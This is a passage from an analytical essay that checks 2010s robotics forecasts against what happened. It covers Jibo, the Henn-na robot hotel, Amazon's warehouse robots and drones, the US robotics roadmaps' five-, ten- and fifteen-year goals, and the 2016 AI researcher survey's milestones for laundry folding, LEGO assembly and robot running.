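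HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) argues that Jibo's makers "did everything right", with the people, the publicity and another $60 million from venture capitalists. They did have the resources, but they would have needed a mass market for a machine whose purpose was still unclear. At a profit of $200 per robot, the company would have had to sell 300,000 robots to recover the $60 million, more than 60 times its advance orders.

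Breazeal expected developers to find uses for Jibo. In a remark quoted by The Robot Report, she predicted that the personal robot revolution would come from a platform that could do many things, in contrast to "niche robots that only vacuum". This repeats the personal computer analogy, and it failed for the same reason. Developers could program Jibo's screen, speaker and cameras, which people already had in their phones, but they could not give it hands. Her forecast has no date, so it cannot be scored, but robot vacuums have sold in the tens of millions.

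The company that made the Jibo robot shut down in November 2018 and sold its technology. The following March, Jibos announced to their owners that the servers the robots relied on would soon be switched off.

### The Henn-na Hotel

H.I.S., a Japanese travel company, opened the Henn-na Hotel ("strange hotel") in July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a theme park near Nagasaki. A robot dinosaur and a female humanoid robot stood at reception, a trolley carried luggage, and a doll on the bedside table answered questions. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Hideo Sawada, who ran the park, wanted robots to provide more than 90% of the hotel's services "in the future", and Business Standard reported that he hoped to build 1,000 such hotels worldwide. Neither statement included a target date.

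H.I.S. had a serious business case for its robot hotel, whose labour costs it put at a quarter to a third of those of an ordinary hotel of the same size, according to Toyo Keizai's *Hidden Ambitions in a Robot Hotel*. It seems to have come close to that estimate. The first hotel opened with thirty staff, but when the second opened near Tokyo Disney Resort in 2017, each hotel needed only seven, according to PTS's *JAPAN 'STRANGE HOTEL' ENTERTAINS GUESTS WITH ROBOT STAFF*.

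Much of that saving probably had little to do with robots. Blooloop's *HIS* describes guests checking in on a touch panel while the dinosaur stood behind the desk, and any hotel can install a touch panel.

The robots at Japan's Henn na Hotel created extra work for staff. In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had removed half of its 243 robots. According to HR Reporter's *Humans 1, Robots 0*, a staff member said the job was easier now that guests no longer kept calling for help with them. Popular Science's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews*, quoting The Economist, notes that the luggage carriers could not climb stairs or go outside. Hotel Management Network reported that Churi, the bedside doll, could not tell guests when the theme park opened, which they could by then ask their phones.

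Churi, the bedside doll, also mistook snoring for speech and woke people up. If a doll listened for eight hours a night in each of the hotel's 144 planned rooms, that would total 1,152 hours, so even one false alarm per thousand hours would wake a guest about once a night on average. With a doll in every room, Churi would also make up more than half of the 243 robots, so the reported "layoffs" may have been mostly bedside dolls.

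H.I.S. meanwhile planned to expand from six hotels to 100 by 2021 and to sell its unmanned reception system to 1,000 hotels, Blooloop reported. The expansion would have required doubling the number of hotels every year for about four years. In 2019 the chain had 13, and H.I.S. had cut its target to 26 in Japan by 2022, according to Kodama's *Potentials and Issues of An Robot Hotel*. The pandemic then emptied Japan's hotels, which is a fair excuse for missing the smaller target but not the larger one, which H.I.S. had already dropped.

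Henn-na has done reasonably well as a hotel chain. *Analyzing Reviews of Henn na Hotel!* (2026), by the marketing company mov, found 23 locations with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. At one Tokyo branch, holograms of samurai and dinosaurs now greet guests at an unmanned reception, according to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*. The branch's manager said that H.I.S. had used robots from the start to cut labour costs and to stand out from competitors. Holograms serve both aims without having to move around the hotel.

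H.I.S. automated the front desk, the easiest part to replace, and then added talking robots that sometimes needed help. People still do the manual work. *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (Mark, 2026) describes human "stagehands" at the chain's Tokyo hotel who tidy the bedrooms, water the plants and remove cobwebs. Asia Business Daily's *Don't look at me, don't look at me* adds that some locations rehired staff after voice recognition errors and mechanical failures.

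Other hotels did better with a simpler robot. In 2014 the Californian company Savioke introduced a wheeled robot that carried towels and toothbrushes to guest rooms. It called the lift by radio because it could not press the button, and it phoned the room when it arrived so that the guest could open the lid and take the item out. This design avoided the need for robotic hands, and hotels in many countries now use similar robots.

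### Robots with arms

Rethink Robotics, Rodney Brooks's company, got further than the makers of Pepper and Jibo because its robots did useful work. It sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots between 2012 and 2018. Baxter had two arms on a pedestal and a screen with cartoon eyes that looked towards whatever it was about to reach for. In *Rosie the Robot Won't Be Cleaning Your House Anytime Soon*, Vanian (2016) explains that a worker could teach Baxter by taking hold of an arm and showing it what to pick up and where to put it, but notes that such machines typically performed only one task.

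Baxter was safe to stand beside because Rethink put springs between its motors and joints. The springs yielded when the arm bumped into someone, and the robot could measure the force from how far they stretched. They also made Baxter less precise. If a shoulder joint gives by one degree, a hand a metre away moves by 17 millimetres, and although the controller can correct much of that, the arm has to slow down to do it. Factories wanted speed and accuracy. Sawyer, released in 2015, was more precise and had a single arm, like the rival machines from Denmark's Universal Robots, which sold far better. A photograph in HR Reporter shows a Sawyer making coffee at a "Henn na Cafe" in Tokyo in January 2018. Rethink closed that October after a planned sale of the company fell through.

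Honda started work on walking robots in 1986 and presented ASIMO in 2000 as a future helper for people, but did not say when it would reach homes. It stopped developing the robot around 2018 and held its last public demonstration in March 2022. Fortune calls ASIMO, Pepper and Sony's QRIO "cool-but-impractical". Honda had patient owners, skilled engineers and more than thirty years, but these are not enough to make a successful product if no one has found a use for the robot.

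The British company Moley took the opposite approach and built the surroundings to suit the robot. In 2015 it showed a prototype with two robotic hands that replayed a chef's recorded movements. This works only if every pan and ingredient is exactly where it was during the recording, so Moley had to sell the whole kitchen along with the arms. A household cooks too few meals to spread out the cost of a special kitchen the way Amazon can spread the cost of a special building over millions of parcels.

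In 2016 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, said it wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. It believed learning algorithms could "eventually" become reliable enough (quoted in Stewart, 2017, *What happened to the domestic robot revolution?*). In 2019 its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. OpenAI then closed the team, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later explained that other fields had far more data to learn from. Outsiders reading a company's goals can easily forget the risk that the company will abandon them.

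Stewart thought money was the main obstacle to home robots, because developers were working for industrial and military customers who could calculate a return. He was right that nobody knew what a household would pay. But Anki, SoftBank and the makers of Jibo spent heavily on robots for ordinary people, and none of them produced one that could do housework.

### Amazon's two forecasts

On 1 December 2013, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told 60 Minutes that drones might deliver small parcels to customers' homes in four or five years. In May 2014 he told shareholders that Amazon would have 10,000 robots in its warehouses by the end of that year, up from about 1,400. He made both forecasts within six months and had the same reasons to sound optimistic, so something else must explain why their results differed.

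Amazon had about 15,000 robots in ten warehouses by December 2014, and it announced its millionth in 2025. Its drones delivered a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016 as part of a small trial. Regular drone deliveries in the United States started in two towns in December 2022, nine years after Jeff Bezos announced the plan in a television interview. Amazon has since closed one of those sites and opened others, but drones still carry a tiny share of its parcels.

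Kiva's warehouse robots were a finished product when Amazon bought the company, and they drove on floors that Amazon owned and could keep people off. A delivery drone has to fly over other people's houses and lower a box into a garden while avoiding wires, trees and dogs. Amazon also needed permission from aviation regulators, and hiring more engineers would not speed that up.

Having one large buyer also helped. Amazon paid for the robots, redesigned its buildings around them and kept all of the savings. But a large buyer is not enough. SoftBank was a large buyer of Pepper and H.I.S. owned the hotels where its robots worked, but both also wanted the robots for publicity, which a robot can provide for a while even if it does no useful work.

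### Which company dates deserve belief

Company announcements in the 2010s were wrong about Jibo, Moley and the hundred planned hotels, but a forecaster who ignored them all would have missed the decade's largest success in service robots. Company plans were useful when they called for more units of an existing machine, and the IFR's mid-2010s projections held up for the same reason.

Brooks's own record outside robotics shows a similar split. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews forecasts he made in 2018, some of them in response to claims by the head of SpaceX. He was more cautious than the company about its new rocket, but still too optimistic. However, the growth in flights of its existing rocket, the Falcon 9, surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later.

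Repeat orders from customers who don't benefit from the robot's fame are a better sign that a company's forecast will hold up than the existence of a product. Kiva and the makers of robot floor cleaners had such orders before 2012. Jibo's 4,800 advance orders were a weaker sign, since none of the buyers had used the robot. An existing product is not enough, because Pepper was already on sale and H.I.S. had six hotels when it promised a hundred.

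The dates in the table suggest at least doubling a company's estimate when its plan depends on something nobody has yet built. Pepper took 12 months instead of eight, and Jibo took 38 months instead of about 17. Regular drone deliveries took nine years instead of four or five, and Moley's kitchen took more than five years instead of two, at about 25 times the planned price. Even doubling is optimistic, because it leaves out the robots that never arrived. But these are famous cases, and journalists write more about failures than about robots that arrive on schedule, so the typical company estimate was probably somewhat more accurate.

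*World's First Robot-Run Hotel Set to Open in China by 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a hotel in Shenzhen plans to use robots from the Chinese company Pudu Robotics for check-in, luggage, cleaning, room service and security by 2027. Pudu already sells robots that carry things and clean floors, so most of that list could be ready on time. If "cleaning" includes making the beds and scrubbing the bathrooms, the hotel will probably need people for it in 2027, as the Henn-na Hotel still does.

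## Milestones in research roadmaps

Starting in 2009, American roboticists met every few years to write a national roadmap, and several editions set out what robots should be able to do five, ten and fifteen years later. University researchers had no robot to sell, so they had less reason than Jibo's makers to promise one soon, but they did need to win research funding.

The goals for recognising objects and navigating buildings held up fairly well. The goals for robot hands held up where they were modestly worded, but the target date for a near-human hand moved from 2028 to 2035 between two editions. Researchers also underestimated how long it would take to make a robot that has arms and is safe enough for an ordinary home.

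### Goals at five, ten and fifteen years

The 2013 edition of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* drew on five workshops, one each on manufacturing, health care, service robots, space and defence. Participants in the manufacturing workshop first described work they wanted robots to do. In one example, a robot in a five-person machine shop makes a one-off wheelchair control in a day, takes instructions by voice and gesture, and cleans up a coolant spill between jobs. The participants then listed the capabilities such work needs and set goals for each at 5, 10 and 15 years. Counting from publication in March 2013, the goals fall due in 2018, 2023 and 2028. The 2009 edition used the same intervals, according to the Computing Research Association's notice *2016 Robotics Roadmap and the National Robotics Initiative 2.0* (2017).

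The manufacturing chapter uses the same three dates for every subject, from robotic hands to nano-robots that deliver drugs to the number of graduate students in robotics. The participants were asking how far each field could get by a fixed date, which is easier than estimating how long a problem will take. As a result, even a problem needing thirty years got a fifteen-year goal.

The service chapter also attaches a condition to its goals, calling them "possible with sustained research and development". By spring 2016 the federal National Robotics Initiative had put more than $150 million into over 200 projects, according to *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016). The government then ended the programme, a decision criticised in the Computing Community Consortium's 2024 roadmap. But companies spent far more in the same years (Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva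 alone), so a shortage of money is a weak excuse for a missed goal.

The table scores a selection of goals from the 2013 edition and its successors, shortened here.

| Goal | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: laboratory robots navigate safely and do simple pick-and-place | 2018 | Met on time |
| 2013: robots find and recognise hundreds of objects in clutter | 2018 | Met on time |
| 2013: simple hands grasp robustly | 2018 | Met in a narrower form |
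| 2013: cars drive in any well-marked town as safely as a person | 2018 | Not met |
| 2013: hands with ten or more joints do limited dexterous manipulation | 2023 | Met early |
| 2013: robots use stairs, clear obstacles and reliably complete tasks | 2023 | Met in a narrower form |
| 2013: a robot learns to prepare a meal in a regular home by demonstration | 2023 | Met in a narrower form |
| 2013: inherently safe mobile robots with arms in all homes, hotels and schools | 2023 | Not met |
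| 2013: one person supervises 1,000 mobile robots | 2023 | Cannot be scored |
| 2013: hands with near-human touch handle factory parts | 2028 | Not yet due |
| 2016: cars drive in any city and on unpaved roads, as safely as the average car | 2026 | Met in a narrower form |
| 2020: cheap grippers pick unfamiliar flat-faced objects from bins | 2025 | Met on time |
| 2024: robots as ubiquitous as computing | 2034 | Not yet due |

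### Seeing, moving and learning

The perception goal for 2018 was the most ambitious of the early goals that were met. Neural networks gave robots the ability to identify objects, which they had lacked in 2012. The 2020 roadmap, also from the Computing Community Consortium, reports that the error rate on a standard test of image classification fell from more than 25% to less than 2.5% in a decade, half the human rate. The test has a thousand categories, so the goal of identifying "hundreds of objects" was well within reach by 2018. The roadmap also warns that an error rate low enough for a photo album can be far too high for a machine. For example, a car that fails to detect a person in front of it 1% of the time is unacceptable.

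The mobility goals covered robots that act on what they see. The 2018 goal required only simple tasks in research laboratories with a limited set of objects, and many laboratories had such robots by then. The 2023 goal was for robots to work in whole buildings, climbing stairs, clearing things out of their way and recovering from some failures. Boston Dynamics's Spot climbs stairs and repeats an inspection round on its own, but only after a person has steered it along the route once. Robots that fetched things in homes were less dependable. Around the end of 2023, researchers from New York University and Meta tested a system called OK-Robot in ten homes, and it picked up and dropped off the requested object in 58.5% of attempts. Because the 2023 goal required reliable performance, robots met it only in a narrower form.

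Another goal for 2023 was to demonstrate a robot that people could teach complex tasks "such as meal preparation in a regular home". Moley's robot kitchen had replayed a chef's movements in 2015, but only in a kitchen built for it. Stanford researchers came closer in January 2024, days after the deadline, with Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels. A person guided its arms through a task a few dozen times, and a neural network learned to repeat the task from the camera images, which was the method the participants had in mind. The robot sautéed and served a piece of shrimp, though it failed at this more often than it succeeded.

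The participants proposed measuring progress in fleets of warehouse and hospital robots by the number of robots that one person can supervise. They put it at around 10 in 2012 and wanted 100 in five years and 1,000 in ten. At the end of 2014, Amazon had 15,000 robots in ten warehouses, an average of 1,500 per building. If one person at a screen supervised each building, Amazon had already passed the ten-year goal. If 15 people also walked the floor to pick up dropped goods and restart stuck machines, the ratio was only about 94. Nobody defined who counts as a supervisor, so we can't tell whether the goal was met.

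**Safety.** The participants expected worldwide safety standards for every category of service robot by 2018, and "inherently safe" robots with arms in all homes, hotels and schools by 2023. ISO published a standard for personal care robots in 2014, but ten years later the Computing Community Consortium's editors still listed safety standards among the things collaborative robots needed before companies could deploy them more widely.

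The participants expected armless robots to be safe in homes five years before robots with arms, and that order makes physical sense. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second has 0.18 joules of kinetic energy. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second has 30 joules, about 170 times as much, and its arms can also drop a pan or trap a child's fingers. The participants wanted the hardware itself to be harmless, but a robot strong enough to lift a full pan can also hurt someone. In 2023 households could not buy such a robot, let alone one that was safe in every home.

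### The robot hand

The goals for hands are in the manufacturing chapter, but they mattered just as much for service robots, since nearly every application the service workshop considered involved opening doors and picking things up.

The first goal was for hands with few independent joints to achieve "robust whole-hand grasp acquisition" by 2018, which means closing the fingers and palm firmly around an object. Such a hand has few motors, each driving several joints. If one cord closes a whole finger, the lowest segment stops when it touches the object while the segments above it keep curling until they touch it too, so the finger takes the object's shape without software measuring it. Companies were already selling simple hands when the goal was written. Falco, Marvel and Messina (2014), in *A Roadmap to Progress Measurement Science in Robot Dexterity and Manipulation*, wrote for the US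 standards agency NIST that industry's hands had few joints and typically three fingers.

The goal is hard to assess because the participants gave no test for "robust". Falco and colleagues wanted standard measurements, and pointed to a procedure for artificial hands that scores a wearer's speed and success on 26 tasks. Two years later NIST held a workshop to compare existing hands with the roadmap's goals. According to its announcement, *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking*, designs varied so much that it was hard to draw quantitative conclusions about them. In 2020 the Computing Community Consortium's editors judged that robots could pick identical parts of known shape out of a bin, a problem "to some degree" solved, but could not reliably grasp unfamiliar objects. So simple hands met the 2018 goal only for familiar objects.

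The 2020 edition added a five-year goal for tools simpler than a robot hand. Low-cost two-jaw grippers and suction cups were to pick unfamiliar rigid objects with flat faces out of cluttered bins almost as reliably as people. By 2025 several companies were selling warehouse robots that did this with boxes and packets. The edition gives 500 grasps an hour as the pace of a human packer. A robot that works at that pace and fails 5% of the time needs help 25 times an hour. If each rescue takes a minute, one person can look after two such robots, or twelve if the failure rate is 1%.

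Objects that bend or lie tangled together remained harder for robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research agenda from the group Grid Robotics, mentions that workers still have to take over items that Amazon's touch-sensitive picking robot cannot handle.

The second goal, for 2023, was a hand with ten or more independent joints that could do "limited dexterous manipulation". The British company Shadow Robot was already selling a hand with 20 motors when the roadmap came out, but it lacked software that could coordinate the joints while fingers kept gaining and losing contact with an object. In July 2018 OpenAI showed a Shadow hand turning a lettered block in its fingers until the requested face pointed the right way. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's cube, though with a low success rate. Because the goal asked only for limited dexterity, it was met about five years early. By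 2023 the hardware had also become affordable, as researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had published plans for a hand with 16 joints that a laboratory could build for about $2,000.

Few robots at work in 2023 had such hands, as the service workshop had partly expected. Its participants thought that existing hands could do much more with better software, and that many useful jobs might not need better hands. That judgment has held up well. For example, the robot that cooked the shrimp had a simple two-jaw gripper on each arm.

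The third goal, for 2028, is much harder. It calls for a complex hand that moves better than a human one, has almost as dense a sense of touch, and can manipulate the objects that factory workers handle. Hands on sale in 2026 have enough joints, but their touch sensors are much sparser than a human's. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, sells a hand with 20 joints and 94 touch sensors, while the skin of a human palm and fingers has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres. Laboratories can match human skin on a fingertip, for example by using a tiny camera to watch a soft gel deform. Covering a whole hand is harder, and the gel wears out. The 2020 editors asked for hands that last thousands of hours without repair, and a hand that works two shifts a day, 250 days a year, runs for 4,000 hours a year. Somebody may demonstrate a hand that meets the goal's wording by 2028, but factories will probably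 have to wait longer for one they can rely on.

### Christensen's check in 2016

Henrik Christensen, who led the roadmaps, reviewed their progress before the first goals were due. He and his colleagues held two workshops in March 2016 and wrote a report that was blunter than the roadmaps. They wrote that many impressive robots worked only under tightly constrained conditions and were "at best 'demos'". They also said that factory robots lacked the dexterity of a three-year-old playing with Lego, and that nobody had yet delivered a home robot for daily assistance that truly succeeded on cost, robustness and performance.

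That autumn he presented the 2016 edition. Bigelow (2016), in *New U.S. "Roadmap" Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*, reported his assessment that self-driving cars were moving faster than expected, while grippers, easy-to-use interfaces and the integration of hardware with software were moving more slowly. His university, the University of California San Diego, wrote in a press release that the cars had "far outpaced" the 2013 predictions.

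The 2013 edition of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* contains two contradictory forecasts for self-driving cars. Its service chapter describes the fully autonomous car as "still decades away", while its manufacturing chapter predicts that by 2018 cars would drive about as safely as a person in any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads. By 2016 the cars were well ahead of the first forecast and behind the second. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel, and the few cars that Waymo, Google's sister company, ran without a driver operated only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

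The 2016 edition postponed the goal from 2023 to 2026. Its ten-year forecast, as Bigelow quotes it, repeats the 2013 edition's almost word for word. Both predict cars that drive in any city and on unpaved roads, as safely as the average car. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but this is still far short of driving in any city.

Christensen knew that the early mileage of self-driving cars proved little about their safety. He pointed out that American drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents. Christensen and colleagues put the distance that one company's cars had driven at 1.5 million miles. Human drivers would average 0.015 fatal accidents over that distance, so a record without one was almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as people. Christensen also told his audience that children born in 2016 would never have to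 learn to drive. That prediction can't be judged yet, since the oldest of them are ten.

He was right about grippers, but the press release's forecast for home robots was too optimistic. It announced that a major wave of companion robots was about to enter the market. Several were released, including Jibo in 2017, but their makers soon closed.

Interfaces were behind in 2016 but later moved ahead. Christensen wanted home-care robots to be as easy to control as a television. According to the 2024 edition, large AI models already let people simply talk to robots and teach them partly through language. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then beat specially trained robot software on many benchmarks in 2026 without any training for the tasks. The 2013 goal for 2028 was for an operator to be able to program a complex job in about the time the job takes. Giving the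 instruction now takes seconds, and the robot's ability to carry it out now lags behind.

### What the later editions changed

The Computing Community Consortium's 2020 edition, which 79 people prepared in workshops, sets a fifteen-year goal for hands that closely resembles the one from 2013. By 2035, complex hands with touch sensing almost as dense as a human's should perform dexterous tasks with nearly human skill. A medium-complexity hand that can adjust its grip without letting go is due in 2030, while the 2013 participants expected a medium-complexity hand with limited dexterity by 2023. The target for driving also slipped, from cars that could drive anywhere a person can by 2028 to wide availability of such cars by 2035.

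In both cases the goal was still fifteen years away after seven years. The comparison is slightly unfair because the new goals are stricter. The 2020 hand has to handle unfamiliar objects, and the cars have to be on sale. Even so, the editors evidently did not think either problem was seven years closer to a solution.

The editors also set the first measurable goals for legged robots in this comparison. They informally estimated that a legged robot at the time ran for about four to six hours before something broke. A person usually steered it with a hobbyist's radio control. Their goal for 2025 was for a legged robot to walk on level ground at 0.8 metres a second for five hours, a distance of 14.4 kilometres. Unitree lists more than five hours of walking without a load for its four-legged B2. Four-legged robots therefore met the endurance goal on time, but humanoids, which typically run for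 about two hours on a charge, did not. The editors expect humanoids to work robustly in completely unstructured surroundings by 2035.

In the 2024 edition, the sections on perception, control and planning describe needed research but set no five-, ten- or fifteen-year goals. For hands, the editors ask for dense, wear-resistant touch sensors that cover the whole hand, and note that commercial touch sensors have hardly changed in a decade. The least precise forecast in the series, that robots would become as ubiquitous as computers, became more specific. In 2013 the timeframe was "over the next decades". In 2024 the editors thought this likely "within the next decade", though they doubted that it would happen in the United States.

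### The panel's general judgment

The service workshop's overall forecast may be its most useful. The workshop expected general autonomy to come into wide use between 2023 and 2028, and limited or semi-autonomous products to arrive sooner.

The second half of the forecast came true. Sales of carrier robots for warehouses and hospitals, floor cleaners and hotel delivery robots grew during the following decade, and each machine could do only one kind of job. Companies also run many robots as the hybrid systems the participants expected, with remote staff taking over when a machine gets stuck. In the homes, factories and warehouses that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* surveys, human operators repeatedly supply the judgment that the robots lack.

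The first half was right that general autonomy would not arrive before 2023, and there are two years left for the autonomy it promised to arrive. The American company Figure AI tested its humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes, and the robot completed 56% of whole tasks without a mistake or a safety intervention. At that rate, a household that asks for five chores a day would see all five done correctly about one day in 18. No robot could have attempted this test in 2012, so the participants' estimate of fifteen years may be only slightly too short.

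A Stanford University panel made a more cautious forecast in September 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report from a project that plans to assess AI periodically for a century. The report covered eight areas of city life, as Grosz and Stone (2018) describe in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. The panel expected special-purpose home and service robots to deliver packages, clean offices and improve security. It thought technical limits and the cost of reliable mechanical parts would keep commercial robots in narrow uses for the foreseeable future.

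With four years to go, the 2016 forecast is a good description of what people buy. It is close to a "no earlier than" forecast, which is easier to get right, but it did contradict other claims at the time, including the press release about companion robots. It will have failed if households are buying robots for general housework in large numbers by 2030.

European researchers published their own roadmap, *Robotic Visions to 2020 and Beyond*, around the same time as the first American one. *Roadmap to the Future*, an article from an automation trade site, compares the two and finds that they largely overlap, although the two groups had different aims and methods. Both groups expected robots to be ubiquitous in the future economy. Neither version of this forecast can be scored, and the agreement adds little support because researchers on both continents were reading the same papers and asking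 their governments for the same kind of funding.

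## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers individually, whereas the roadmap panels had agreed on shared goals in workshops. The team wrote to more than 1,600 researchers, asked each for dates or probabilities, and combined the answers statistically. Most of the questions were about software, but in three of them respondents had to estimate when a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop worker, assemble any LEGO set, and outrun the fastest people.

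The surveyed researchers expected robots to match people at folding laundry in early 2022, at assembling LEGO in late 2024 and at running a race in 2028, but the race came first. In April 2026, a Chinese humanoid ran a half marathon nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record, while the best-documented laundry robots were still several times slower than a person.

### From answers to a date

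For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. Respondents differed little from a sample of those who did not respond, though they had spent slightly less time in the field. To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, each person saw only four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. As a result, 30 people answered the laundry question, 35 the LEGO question and 28 the race question.

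AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counted a milestone as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any had done so. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

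The team then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of a task being feasible by 2026 at 90%, 60% and 15%, the average is 55%, so the median date falls a little before 2026, even though one of them thinks the task very unlikely by then.

A median forecast date leaves a 50% chance that the task will take longer. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recalculated the 2016 curves and published the years at which they reach 25% and 75%. For laundry these are early 2018 and late 2030, and for LEGO 2019 and 2034. By December 2026 the laundry curve stood at roughly two-thirds, so respondents as a group had given about a one in three chance that the task would still not be feasible. For LEGO the chance was somewhat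 more than two in five. If the two tasks were independent, the chance of both being late would be about one in seven. But both depend on robot hands, so they would tend to be late together, which makes it less surprising that both were.

The way the team asked the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts published separate medians for the two halves of the respondents, which are converted into calendar years here.

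| Task | Asked for years: 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Asked for chances: by 2026 and by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2018, late 2021, 2026 | 55%, 95% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2021, 2026, 2031 | 57.5%, 85% |
| Win the 5 km race | 2021, 2026, 2036 | 30%, 70% |

Respondents asked to name a year were 90% sure that the laundry milestone would be reached by 2026, while those asked to name a probability gave it little more than an even chance. The first group's much bolder forecast did worse. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later comparison of the survey with events, uses the first group's median years, which puts the LEGO milestone in 2026 instead of late 2024. Grace and colleagues averaged the two groups because they had no good evidence about which kind of question produces better forecasts.

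The respondents were machine learning experts, and most did not build robots. Grace and colleagues pointed to a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, in which roboticists and AI experts gave very similar dates for when machines would outperform people at everything. That similarity offers some reassurance about the broad question but little about laundry, where knowing how often a gripper drops clothing would probably help.

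| Forecast | Median date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A machine folds laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Not met |
| A robot without specialised hardware assembles any LEGO set from the instructions | Late 2024 | Not met |
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | Met early |
| Machines can do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not yet due |
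| The same for a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
| The same for a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

### The race

In April 2025 Beijing E-Town, a technology district in the south of the city, held a half marathon for humanoids and people. Of the 21 robots that started, six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, an average of about 38 minutes per 5 km, which is a slow jog. Operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

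More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. A robot built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Honor's robots also took second and third place. English-language reports call the winner either Flash or Lightning. Global Times (2026), a Chinese newspaper, compares the winning time with the men's world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds, set by the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo in Lisbon the month before.

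The survey asked about 5 km, which people run at a faster pace than a half marathon. The robot ran 21.1 km at about 143 seconds per kilometre, and at that pace it would finish 5 km in 11 minutes 57 seconds. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran 5 km on the road in 12:49 in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda ran 5,000 metres on the track in 12:35 in 2020. The robot's lead therefore shrinks from 12% over the half marathon to about 7% against the road time and 5% against the track time. It would probably run faster over the shorter distance, since its motors would have less time to heat up.

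Support crews gave the robots an advantage by following in vehicles and changing batteries that ran low or overheated. But China Today reports that the teams had cut a change to under ten seconds and that one robot needed only one in the whole race. At least one of that robot's two batteries must have lasted 10 km or more, so a robot could run a 5 km race on a single charge. However, the robots' course was harder than that of a record-setting road race, with 100 metres of climbing, slopes of up to 8% and turns of nearly 90 degrees.

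A stronger objection is that people steered many of the robots. Only about 40% of the entrants could run without remote control. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 and ranked all the entrants together. The winner navigated on its own, although the rules let staff step in under four specified circumstances. The survey question required a two-legged body but set no condition on support crews, so the result satisfies it.

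Honor's robot beat a recorded time over 21 km instead of racing an opponent over 5 km. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record, and ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Robots were thus faster than the best people at 100 metres, 400 metres and 21 km, which leaves little doubt that they could also be faster at the distances in between.

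The forecast looks even later under the survey's definition of "feasible". Honor's team won in April 2026, so if it needed less than a year, the milestone was already feasible in the spring of 2025, when most robots could not finish the course. The 50% date of 2028 was two to three years too late. Respondents who named a year did better, with a median answer of 2026.

ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra finished its run in 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier and fell. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and motor performance all get harder to manage with speed. He thought the fall raised more important questions, such as whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle and carry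 on after a mistake, none of which the survey asked about.

### Laundry and LEGO

In 2010, six years before the survey, a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 towels in 50 attempts, taking about 25 minutes for each. In 2022, the forecast year, a system called SpeedFolding, also developed partly at Berkeley, folded crumpled garments in just under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. If a practised shop worker needs 20 seconds to fold a T-shirt, the robot was about six times too slow.

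Later robots became more dependable, but not much faster. In April 2025 the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics had a robot fold napkins for 24 hours without help. It folded about 850, with a success rate of 99.4%, and the company put its speed at 60% of a person's. That is one napkin about every 100 seconds, so the comparison assumes that a person takes about a minute per napkin. Napkins are also flat, identical squares, which are easier to fold than shop clothes with hoods, sleeves and buttons.

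In early 2026 Weave Robotics, another Californian start-up, began selling households a laundry-folding machine called Isaac 0 for $7,999. It stands in one place and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, or one to three minutes per garment if the load contains 30. When the machine gets stuck, a remote worker helps it.

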